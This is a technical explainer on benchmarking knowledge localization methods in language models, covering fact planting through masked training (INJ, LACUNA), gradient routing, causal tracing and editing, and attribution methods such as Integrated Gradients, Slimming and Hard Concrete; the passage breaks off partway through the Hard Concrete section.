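# Testing knowledge localization methods on facts planted in known weights

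## Why a localization method needs a test with a known answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. What it learns from its training text is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Knowledge localization means trying to find which weights hold a particular item, such as the capital of Ireland or somebody's phone number. A localization method scores parts of a model by how responsible they are for a given fact or memorized text, and the researcher picks out the highest-scoring parts.

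Researchers want to know where a model stores information largely for practical reasons. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, can reproduce private contact details word for word. Anyone who knew which weights held those details could try to remove them and leave the rest of the model alone, which researchers call unlearning. Knowing where an outdated fact is stored might also help in correcting it. But a localization method always returns a list of top-scoring parts, whether or not they hold the information. For an ordinary model, nobody can check the list because nobody knows which weights hold the information.

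### Feed-forward layers and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token, and two components add to it. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward layer works on each token's vector by itself, in two steps:

$$h = \sigma(Wx), \qquad o = Vh$$

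Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $W$ the matrix of input weights, $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function (one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), $h$ the activations of the hidden units, and $V$ the matrix of output weights. The hidden vector is typically four times as long as $x$. Multiplying $V$ by $h$ amounts to taking the columns of $V$, scaling each one by its activation and adding them up:

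$$o = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

Suppose a layer had only three hidden units, with activations 0.2, 0 and 1.5. Its output would be $0.2v_1 + 1.5v_3$. The second unit adds nothing for this token, though it may be very active for the next.

In this literature, a neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer together with the weight vector $v_i$ that it adds to the layer's output. Setting the neuron's activation $h_i$ to zero removes $v_i$ from the sum. Retraining only $v_i$ changes what the neuron adds when it is active and leaves its input weights unchanged.

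Sukhbaatar and colleagues had suggested by 2019 that feed-forward layers resemble memories, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what those memories store in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They interpreted each row of $W$ as a key that responds to some pattern in the text so far, and the matching column of $V$ as the value that the key retrieves. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, one key in the lowest layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

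The results for the values are weaker. In the upper layers, the token that a value vector favoured most matched the next token of the passage that activated its key most strongly in up to 3.5 percent of cases. That is far above the 0.0004 percent expected from random guessing, but far too low to treat the values as a dictionary of next tokens. In the lower ten layers, the agreement was close to zero.

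Feed-forward layers are also worth examining because of their size. They hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, by Geva and colleagues' count. The view of these layers as memories is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes them in the same terms and presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what they do.

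The way memories combine makes it hard to find a fact in a handful of neurons. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of their examples, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value vector in it, so the output usually comes from a mixture. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) accordingly treat the whole output matrix as the memory in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They describe the key as a pattern of activations across many neurons, in which no single neuron has to represent anything.

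### Memorized sequences and facts

Chang and colleagues split a sequence of text into a prefix and a suffix. They count the sequence as memorized if the model, given the prefix and always choosing the most probable next token, nearly reproduces the suffix. The memorized sequences they found in GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, include the MIT software licence, the digits of pi and a journalist's email address.

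A model that knows a fact should be able to supply it in many wordings. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used 27,738 such triples and an average of 8.6 sentence templates per relation to make 253,448 fill-in-the-blank prompts for BERT, an early model that predicts missing words.

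Locating a fact is different from locating a memorized sequence. A neuron that scores highly on "The capital of Ireland is" may be responding to the syntax, or to the word "capital". Dai and colleagues guard against this by scoring neurons separately on each wording of a fact and keeping only those that score highly on most of them. This filter doesn't work for a memorized sequence, because the wording is what the model memorized. Deletion is also different, because a model that can no longer recite the licence might still answer questions about its terms. A method that does well on recited text may not do well on facts.

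### What a claim of localization asserts

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) defines localization as identifying the components of a model responsible for a certain behaviour. This definition depends heavily on what "responsible" means.

If the located weights are necessary, the model loses the behaviour without them. Dai and colleagues tested something like this by setting the activations of a fact's "knowledge neurons" (about four per fact) to zero. The probability of the correct answer fell by 29 percent on average, against 1.5 percent for neurons picked by raw activation. Most of the probability survived, so these neurons are necessary only to a degree. The test can also miss parts that matter. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point to evidence that some components of language models act as backups, which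 do little in normal operation and take over when another component is off. Removing a part that the model uses may then change the output very little.

Sufficiency means that the located weights are enough to produce the behaviour. A few neurons are never literally sufficient, since any answer also needs word representations, attention and grammar. A workable test is to start with a model that cannot produce the fact, change only the located weights, and see whether the fact appears. This is impossible for a fact from ordinary training, because nobody has a copy of the model that lacks that fact but is otherwise identical.

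A localization claim also needs specificity, the degree to which removing the located parts harms only the target. Without this requirement, one could name the entire model, which is both necessary and sufficient for everything it does. Chang and colleagues exclude the token embeddings (the vectors that stand for individual tokens at the model's input and output) from their search for this reason, since the model needs them for every sentence. Dai and colleagues examined specificity by counting the neurons that pairs of facts shared. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of their roughly four neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Some of the neurons they located may therefore relate more to "capital of" in general than to the particular fact about Dublin.

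### Why the obvious checks fail

Checking whether a second attribution method (any procedure that assigns parts of a model their share of credit for an output) picks the same weights does not show that either method is correct. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) explain in *LACUNA* that this check is circular, because scoring one method against a target defined by another measures only their agreement. If both methods favour neurons with large activations, for instance, they will pick many of the same neurons whether or not the fact depends on them.

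The more popular check is to edit the located weights and see whether the model's answer changes as intended. In the best-known example, Meng and colleagues first use a localization method called causal tracing. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The clean run gives "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which greatly lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its clean value, then measure how much of that probability returns.

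Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers accounted for most of the effect at that position. Meng and colleagues then built an editing method, ROME, which makes a small algebraic change to one feed-forward output matrix so that the vector for "Space Needle" retrieves, say, "Paris". The edits worked well, and the researchers took this as support for their account of where facts are stored.

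Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing results predict which layers can be edited successfully. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly, edited them at different layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. At layer 6, the usual place for a ROME edit in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8 percent.

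Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing shows where information about a fact travels while the model computes its answer, and that an edit somewhere else can override that information. Their result therefore does not show that causal tracing is wrong. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng's group had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any given fact. If so, edits should succeed in many places, and a successful edit is weak evidence of where the original fact was. The experiments covered short English prompts and two models that are now small and old. Hase and colleagues did find a weak link between tracing results and edit success in one artificial variant of the task, built to resemble causal tracing, but tracing explained only about 3 percent more of the variance there than the choice of layer did.

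Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for the mismatch, and the algebra is short. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" (A) and "The Colosseum is in" (B), and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the hidden activations of one feed-forward layer on each. Because the hidden vector is longer than the output, many directions in it have no effect on the output at all. Let $u$ be a unit direction of this sort, with $Vu = 0$, along which A and B happen to differ. Let $q$ be a second unit direction, at right angles to $u$, along which A and B are the same but which could push the output towards "Paris" if something moved the activations that way. Now combine them into $v = (u+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and overwrite B's value along $v$ with A's. The layer's output changes by

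$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(u \cdot a_A - u \cdot a_B)\,Vq$$

The difference between the prompts along $v$ comes entirely from $u$, which never reaches the output in the untouched model. The intervention changes the answer entirely through $q$, which does not distinguish the prompts. An experimenter who sees the answer change from "Rome" to "Paris" would still conclude that $v$ encodes the city. Makelov and colleagues show that such interventions are approximately equivalent to ROME-style edits, so an edit can succeed by activating a dormant route through the layer, whether or not the layer held the fact.

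The same problem appears outside factual recall. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention). An earlier method had selected 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Nudging those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and nudging random heads did much less, with a p-value of about $10^{-8}$. But the selection and the nudge both came from statistics of the same activations, so the test was partly circular. When Wang and Veitch instead used training to search for the best possible edit at any given set of heads, 16 random heads often did as well as the selected 16. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 of those edits worked as well as fine-tuning the full model. These experiments steered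 a general behaviour rather than stored facts, so they apply to fact localization only by analogy, but they make it hard to treat a successful edit as proof of location.

As Chang and colleagues argue, switching neurons off is a stricter check than editing because it gives the experimenter much less freedom to create new behaviour. They use it on text that models memorized in ordinary training. It gives evidence about whether the neurons are necessary for recalling a text and specific to it, but backup components can compensate for the missing neurons and make the result harder to interpret. There is also no list of the correct neurons to compare with.

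### Settling the answer first

To create a test with a known answer, the experimenter first picks which weights training will change, preferably at random so that the choice doesn't depend on any attribution method. The experimenter then trains the model on text that cannot have been in its earlier training data, using a mask (a list of zeros and ones over the weights) that lets only the chosen weights change. Once the model can reproduce the new text or answer questions about it, the experimenter runs the localization method without giving it the list of chosen weights, and counts how many of those weights the method finds.

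If every other weight stays frozen during planting, the workable version of sufficiency holds by construction, because the model could not produce the text before planting, can produce it afterward, and differs only in the chosen weights. The INJ benchmark of Chang and colleagues and the LACUNA testbed of Boglioni and colleagues both rely on this kind of planting. It gives them a certain answer, but only for an artificial case. Boglioni and colleagues caution that in ordinary models, where every weight can learn from every text, memories may not be very localized. A method that misses the planted weights has failed where a compact answer certainly existed, but a method that finds them must still be tested on knowledge that was not confined to chosen weights.

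## Planting knowledge in chosen weights

INJ, the older of the two benchmarks, plants one sentence at a time. Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences, each defining something that became widely known during 2021. One begins "Gamma variant, also known as lineage P.1". They planted them in two sizes of GPT-2 (124 million and 1.5 billion parameters) and two of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI (2.8 and 6.9 billion). All four models learned from text released before 2021, so they should not have known the sentences already.

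For each sentence, the experimenters start from a fresh copy of the original model. They pool the output vectors $v_i$ of all the feed-forward layers, draw 0.1 or 1 percent of them at random, and freeze everything else, including the input weights of the neurons they have drawn. Then they train the copy on that one sentence with the usual objective of predicting the next token. For a sentence of $T$ tokens, the loss is

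$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} -\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The sum starts at the second token because the model has nothing from which to predict the first. Training stops when the loss falls below 0.05, a typical probability of about 95 percent for each correct token. By then the model can produce the rest of the sentence from the first token alone. The next sentence goes into another fresh copy with another random draw.

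At 0.1 percent, the smallest GPT-2 has 37 trainable vectors, or about 28,000 weights. The largest Pythia model has 524 vectors and roughly 2 million weights, around 0.03 percent of the model. To see whether the choice of vectors mattered, Chang and colleagues repeated the 0.1 percent experiment on the smallest GPT-2 with newly drawn vectors, and the localization methods scored about the same as before.

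### Masking gradients

Freezing the other weights is enough for INJ because the training text is a single sentence. LACUNA mixes the planted text with ordinary text during training, so it has to control which weights each piece of text can change.

They did this through the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. After the model makes its predictions on a text, the training program calculates the gradient by working backward through the network, then uses it to adjust the weights. If the program sets a weight's gradient to zero for a particular text, that text doesn't contribute to the weight's next adjustment.

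Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, turned this into a general training method. Take any point $a$ in the network, and let $b$ run over the points that receive its output. For a training example $z$, gradient routing replaces the usual derivative of the loss $L$ with

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial a} = \sum_{b} \alpha_{ab}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial b}\,\frac{\partial b(z)}{\partial a}$$

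If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient along its connection. The experimenter chooses the $\alpha$ values separately for each example or kind of example. The forward pass doesn't change, so the model still uses the whole network to make predictions.

In a small demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other half, with a penalty that discouraged the network from using more of the code than it needed. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. When a network is trained on only five of the digits, a decoder can still reconstruct the other five quite well from its code,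 so the routing and the penalty must have caused some of the separation.

For a test on language, Cloud and colleagues trained a transformer with 303 million parameters and routed one token, "California". Wherever that was the next token, they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 for every entry of the model's internal vector except one. After training, "California" was the token most closely aligned with that entry. Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Sacramento also ranked near the top, though only "California" had been routed. They call it absorption when the assigned region also takes up related material that nobody assigned to it.

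Absorption helps if the aim is to delete a dangerous subject, because the experimenter does not have to label every relevant document. But if the planted weights also absorb related knowledge from ordinary text, they are less useful as an answer key, because a method may locate them through that knowledge instead of the planted facts.

Knowledge can also leak in the opposite direction, into weights outside the assigned region. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found one cause in the way the earlier version applied its masks. It blocked gradients at the activations. For a feed-forward neuron with input weights $w_i$ and output vector $v_i$, let $g$ be the gradient that arrives at the layer's output. The two sets of weights then have the gradients

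$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = h_i\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (v_i\cdot g)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,x$$

The factor $v_i \cdot g$ is the gradient arriving at the activation $h_i$. Blocking it stops the update to $w_i$ but not the update to the output vector $v_i$, which doesn't contain that factor. Text that the experimenter meant to keep away from $v_i$ therefore still changes it. This leak is not small in INJ, where the planted sentence can be stored only in those output vectors.

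Their alternative, selective gradient masking, calculates the whole gradient and then sets it to zero for every weight that the text should not change. This closes the gap at the output vectors and leaves the gradients of the permitted weights undisturbed, whereas blocking at the activations changes the gradient that reaches earlier parts of the network.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They assigned the Spanish text one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer, and set those weights to zero after training. The new version kept English better and removed Spanish more thoroughly than the earlier one at every level of labelling error they tested. They also left some of the Spanish unlabelled so that it could change any weight. It still mostly changed the Spanish weights, and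 the leakage into the rest of the model fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These models are all very small and cover a short range of sizes, so the trend is only weak evidence about models of the size used in LACUNA.

A second experiment gives a better idea of how much knowledge remains outside the chosen weights. Shilov and colleagues assigned biology to part of a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, deleted that part, and then retrained the model on biology. The model needed 92 million tokens to return to the baseline. A model whose training data had excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed the same number. A model that had gone through RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, needed 13 million. Retraining would probably have been faster if much biology had survived in the other weights.

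Selective gradient masking also switches off the assigned weights in the forward pass when the model trains on text labelled as safe to keep, so the rest of the network is trained to work without them. LACUNA adopts only the gradient masking.

### Six groups of people in one model

Boglioni and colleagues took their planted knowledge from PANORAMA, a collection of 9,674 invented people with names, addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. The texts about each person imitate online writing such as encyclopedia articles, forum discussions, reviews and marketplace listings. The researchers selected 1,200 of these people and divided them into six groups.

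The experimenters also wrote question-and-answer pairs from templates. Each question gives a person's name and up to four other details, such as a birth city or an email address, and then asks for one more. These pairs help the model connect details about the same person, and they match the format the experimenters later use to query the model.

Each of the six groups gets its own mask, which covers a random 5 percent of the eligible weights. An appendix instead gives 5 percent of all the model's parameters, which would be somewhat more. The masks do not overlap, so together they cover 30 percent of the eligible weights. The eligible weights are those in the attention and feed-forward components of every layer except the last two. The embeddings and the normalization layers, which rescale vectors between steps, are excluded. Three of the groups later serve as the forget set and three as the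 retain set.

The training mixture contains 1.4 billion tokens of text about the invented people, 2 billion tokens of questions and answers, and 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text from the corpus used to train OLMo 2, an open model. The program calculates the whole model's gradient for one text at a time. If the text is about a person in group 3, the program sets the gradient to zero outside group 3's mask. If the text is ordinary, it leaves the gradient unchanged. It then adds up the gradients from the batch and updates the weights once.

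Keeping six full masks for a model with 7 billion parameters would take a lot of memory, so the program packs them into one 32-bit number per weight, with one bit for each mask. This allows up to 32 groups. Boglioni and colleagues planted the profiles in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model.

After planting, the models still did not reliably answer questions, so the experimenters trained small add-on matrices in the last two layers, which they had kept free of planted knowledge for this purpose. They trained the matrices on questions about 150 of the 1,200 people and used the other 1,050 as the candidates for the test.

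The profile texts and questions in the mixture add up to 3.4 billion tokens, or about 2.8 million per invented person. Few private individuals get nearly that much coverage in a real training corpus. LACUNA shows what happens to details that are repeated many times in training, in many wordings. A phone number that appears on only one web page might be stored quite differently.

### Choosing the unit and the coverage

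INJ plants knowledge in whole output vectors because several existing localization methods score whole neurons, and Chang and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with them. This also restricts the test to feed-forward layers. If attention helps ordinary models memorize text, INJ cannot test whether a method can find attention's contribution.

LACUNA uses masks made of scattered single weights. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of complete attention heads and neurons, and found no significant difference in how much the models memorized. They chose single weights because this requires no assumption about the model's architecture. It seems that training can use almost any set of weights when the mask is this size.

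However, the choice greatly affects how a localization method performs. Suppose each neuron's output vector has 2,000 weights. A random 5 percent mask will include about 100 of them, give or take 10. Every neuron will then have a similar number of planted weights, so a method that ranks whole neurons has almost no differences to detect. Such a method could be excellent at finding the neurons behind a naturally learned fact and still do no better than chance against LACUNA's key.

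The number of items planted per model also affects what can be tested. INJ plants one sentence per copy, so it has an exact key for each sentence and no other planted text can interfere. But without a second item at a known location, INJ cannot show whether a method picks out the weights for one text without also picking out those for another. LACUNA can test this between groups, because the people to forget and the people to retain are in different weights, but not within a group, where everyone shares a mask and the key does not show which of those weights hold which person's phone number.

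Coverage is the share of eligible weights that a mask allows to learn the planted knowledge. A smaller mask makes a more precise target but leaves fewer weights to store the same knowledge. Neither OLMo model memorized enough of the profiles to be useful at 1 or 2 percent coverage, but both did at 5 percent. Boglioni and colleagues describe this limit as fairly sharp and leave a closer study of it to later work.

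0.1 percent was enough for INJ, but this may not be because one sentence needs less room than hundreds of profiles. One percent of a 1-billion-parameter model is around 10 million weights. With about 200 people to a group, that is some 50,000 weights per person, more than the 28,000 that hold a whole sentence in the smallest GPT-2.

A profile carries more information than a sentence, since PANORAMA has 27 kinds of personal detail, and the model has to retrieve each one to answer a question. The training also differs, because INJ trains on its sentence until the loss is low enough, whereas LACUNA runs through its mixture and measures memorization afterward. Training on the ordinary text in LACUNA's mixture also keeps changing the planted weights for other uses, which might undo some of the memorization. Without an experiment that varies these factors one at a time, the 5 percent figure applies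 only to this mixture and these models, and is not a general minimum for storing facts.

The ordinary text addresses a criticism that Boglioni and colleagues make of INJ, which trains on the new text without balancing it against general language modelling. A copy trained repeatedly on one sentence may also change in other ways, and INJ doesn't correct for this. Mixed training is closer to how models acquire knowledge in practice, but it leaves less certainty about which weights hold the planted fact, as the last part of this section explains.

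### Checking that the planting worked

For INJ, the loss threshold also serves as the check that planting worked, since training continues until the model has memorized the sentence. LACUNA needs a separate measurement, so Boglioni and colleagues use the extraction rate, the percentage of people for whom the model gives the correct detail when asked. The 7-billion-parameter model had a higher rate than the smaller one. Masking clearly reduced memorization compared with training that could change every weight. Birth cities were harder than the other three details they tested, which were email addresses, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

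The released test includes only people whose details could be extracted from the model, with 100 to forget and 100 to retain for each kind of detail. This filter is sensible, since nobody can locate a phone number that the model never learned, but it limits the test to profiles that were successfully stored in 5 percent of the weights.

To check whether planting had damaged the models, they ran HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), MMLU (exam questions), and the easy and hard versions of ARC (science questions). They compared the original model, the model with masked planting, and a model trained on the same material without masks. Most scores were close. The exception was a 4 percent difference on easy ARC for the larger model, and the trend reversed on hard ARC. The models are therefore still usable, but these scores don't show where the profiles are.

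Finally, Boglioni and colleagues checked whether someone could guess the mask from the finished weights. If planted weights were unusually large, for example, a method could score well by detecting their size, even if it couldn't find knowledge. They trained a classifier on the model's own components and obtained an F1 score of 0.485, against 0.438 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of targets found, and a perfect score is 1.

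They call the difference negligible, and it is small, but it comes from only one classifier. The result makes an easy shortcut unlikely, though a subtler one could still exist. The six masks help because someone who could recognize planted weights would still have to work out which group they belonged to.

Chang and colleagues report no comparable check for INJ, where the risk seems greater. INJ trains a few vectors hard on one sentence and leaves every other weight unchanged. If this training lengthens the vectors, any method whose score depends on their length will have an advantage it would not have with knowledge from ordinary training.

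### What the answer key guarantees

INJ changes only the planted vectors, so restoring their old values necessarily recovers the original model, which could not reproduce the sentence.

But this guarantee is about the change to the vectors, and a localization method looks for neurons. If planting changed a vector $v_i$ by $\delta_i$, switching off its neuron removes $h_i(v_i + \delta_i)$, which is both the old contribution and the new one. If the neuron was already important for English grammar, switching it off will damage the sentence for that reason too.

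The planted vectors also rely on the frozen parts of the network, which determine how their neurons activate. Suppose a frozen neuron in layer 3 responds to "Gamma", and a planted neuron in layer 9 uses the resulting signal to make "variant" more likely. Switching off either neuron would prevent the model from completing the phrase. A method that named the layer-3 neuron would have found a neuron that recall depends on, but INJ would count it as a mistake.

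The key can also include neurons that barely affect the output. During planting, the gradient for a vector $v_i$ is the sum of $h_i g$ over the tokens of the sentence. A neuron that is nearly inactive throughout the sentence therefore gets almost no gradient, and even if its vector moves, its contribution $h_i\delta_i$ to the output stays tiny. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input leaves many neurons inactive, so a random draw is likely to include some of these. INJ still scores every planted neuron equally, so a method can lose points for leaving out a neuron that is nearly inactive on the sentence.

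Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee every trained weight contributes. They therefore plant knowledge in fewer vectors, so that the model is more likely to need all of them. They note that the methods found a larger share of the planted neurons when 0.1 percent of the vectors were trained than when 1 percent were, even though a random guess is ten times less likely to be right. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if each vector had to change more and was therefore easier to detect. In that case, some of the 37 vectors trained in the smallest GPT-2 could still contribute nothing.

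LACUNA's guarantee is weaker, because training on ordinary text changes every weight. Setting aside the details of how the optimizer combines gradients, the total change to weight $i$ is roughly

$$\Delta_i = m_i\,p_i + r_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the weight is in a given group's mask and 0 if it is not, $p_i$ is the change that comes from that group's text, and $r_i$ is the change from everything else. In INJ, $r_i$ is zero. In LACUNA it can be nonzero for any weight in the model. Resetting a group's planted weights to their earlier values would thus remove some general learning along with the profiles, and the result would not be a model that anyone had before.

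The mask guarantees that no gradient from a group's text directly changed a weight outside the group's assigned weights. But the planted weights were active while the program calculated all the ordinary updates, so the other weights could adjust to work with them. Selective gradient masking prevents some of this adjustment by switching off the assigned weights during part of the training, which LACUNA does not do. A direct test would be to reset one group's weights, ask the model about the group's members again, and compare the result with that of resetting the same number of random weights. Boglioni and colleagues ran three checks, but these measure other things.

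The groups may also share knowledge. All six contain the same kinds of questions, so each group's weights can learn something about how to answer a request for an email address. If the invented people's addresses tend to be built from their names, weights that learned this pattern from one group can help produce the right address for someone in another. The last two layers, which were trained to answer questions after the facts were planted, also contribute to every answer.

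This should matter least for driver's licence numbers, which Boglioni and colleagues chose as an example of a hard-to-predict detail. An arbitrary string cannot be predicted from a general pattern, and it is hard to see how training on ordinary text could have stored the string in weights outside the mask. The case is much less certain for an email address that can be predicted from a person's name, even if the model has also memorized it.

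## The localization methods under test and how each is computed

Chang and colleagues ran five localization methods on INJ. Each method scores every feed-forward neuron for one sequence at a time. Activations and Integrated Gradients come from earlier research on neurons. Chang and colleagues added Zero-Out, a brute-force search, and adapted Slimming and Hard Concrete from network pruning, which shrinks a network by removing unnecessary parts.

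Three of the methods depend on the memorization loss, which measures how badly the model recites the sequence. For a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$ of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log P(s_t \mid p, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

At each position, the model receives the true text so far, and the formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and one that gives each a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. In INJ the prefix is only the first token, so this loss is the same quantity the experimenters minimized during planting. It starts below 0.05.

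### Zero-Out and Activations

Zero-Out switches off one neuron, runs the model on the sequence again, and records how much the loss rises:

$$A(i) = \ell_{\text{without } i}(x) - \ell(x)$$

If removing a neuron raises the loss from 0.04 to 0.10, the neuron scores 0.06. A negative score means the model reproduces the text better without the neuron. The procedure then restores the neuron and repeats the test on the next one, for a total of 36,864 rounds in the smallest GPT-2 and 524,288 in the largest Pythia.

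Activations needs only one pass through the model. Neuron $i$ adds the vector $h_{i,t}v_i$ to its layer's output at token $t$, and the score is the average length of that vector over the suffix:

$$A(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |h_{i,t}|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

This score captures slightly more than the raw activation that Dai and colleagues used as their baseline, because it counts strongly negative activations and accounts for the length of $v_i$. But it ignores the direction of the vector, so a neuron that adds a long vector to the output can rank first even if that vector makes the correct token less likely. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that many studies have challenged the validity of one-pass scores like this one.

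Planting a fact in INJ changes only output vectors, so every activation on the planted sentence stays unchanged up to and including the first layer that contains a planted neuron. In those layers, Activations can distinguish a planted neuron from the others only through the factor $\lVert v_i\rVert$. In later layers, the activations can change too, because they depend on what the planted neurons in earlier layers have added.

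### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of the correct token's probability with respect to a neuron's activation measures only the effect of a tiny change in that activation, so it can miss the neuron's influence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

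The method averages the gradient along the whole path from a neutral starting point, called the baseline, to the actual value, then multiplies that average by the distance between them. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

Dai and colleagues brought the method to feed-forward neurons, with an activation of zero as the baseline. In the version that Chang and colleagues use, $z$ is the whole hidden vector of one layer at one token, and $P(\alpha z)$ is the probability of the correct next token after the experimenter has replaced $z$ with $\alpha z$. Neuron $i$ then receives

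$$\text{IG}_i(z) = z_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha z)}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{z_i}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N}z\right)}{\partial z_i}$$

The program calculates the sum on the right. It scales the layer from near zero to full strength in $N$ steps and takes the gradient at each step. The neuron's final score is the average of this sum over the suffix tokens.

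Within a layer, the scores at a given token add up to the difference between the probability with the layer intact and the probability with all its neurons off. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness. If switching off the layer's neurons would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.15, the scores must sum to 0.80. This property also provides a check on the calculation, since a sum far from the expected difference means that $N$ is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 percent. Chang and colleagues tried that whole range, saw no improvement from the extra steps, and settled on 20.

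*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which compares ways of finding knowledge neurons, still uses a variant of Integrated Gradients as its baseline method. The path from the baseline input to the actual input doesn't have to be straight. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that other paths also preserve completeness, and may lose only the guarantee that two inputs with identical roles get identical scores.

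### Slimming

Slimming trains a mask for each sequence. Every neuron gets a mask value $m_i$, and the model multiplies the neuron's activation by it before carrying on. All the model's own weights stay frozen. Training then looks for the mask that minimizes

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\sum_i |m_i|$$

where the sum runs over the neurons of all layers. Every mask value starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged, and after each training step the program clips the values to the range from 0 to 1. The second term, an L1 penalty, pulls every value towards zero with the same force $\lambda$. A value stops falling when lowering it further would cost more in memorization loss than it saves in penalty. After training, the neuron's score is simply $m_i$.

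The idea comes from image recognition. *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (2017) trains a network with the same penalty on its existing scaling factors, then treats the channels whose factors end up near zero as unimportant.

Slimming's L1 penalty also shrinks the mask values of neurons that matter, so most values end up between 0 and 1. It isn't obvious how to interpret a value of 0.4 when the aim is a list that either includes a neuron or leaves it out. Chang and colleagues see this as the method's main weakness, because a knockout test can only leave a neuron on or turn it off.

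### Hard Concrete

Penalizing the number of neurons that are on, known as the L0 norm, would be better. A neuron at 0.9 then gets the same penalty as one at 0.3, so training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking a useful neuron's mask value. But a count changes in whole-number jumps, so it has no useful gradient. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) avoids this problem by making each mask value random and penalizing the probability that it is above zero, which changes smoothly.

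For each neuron, training adjusts a positive number $m_i$. To produce a mask value $g_i$, the program draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$r_i = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log m_i}{\beta}\right), \qquad g_i = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,r_i - 0.1)\bigr)$$

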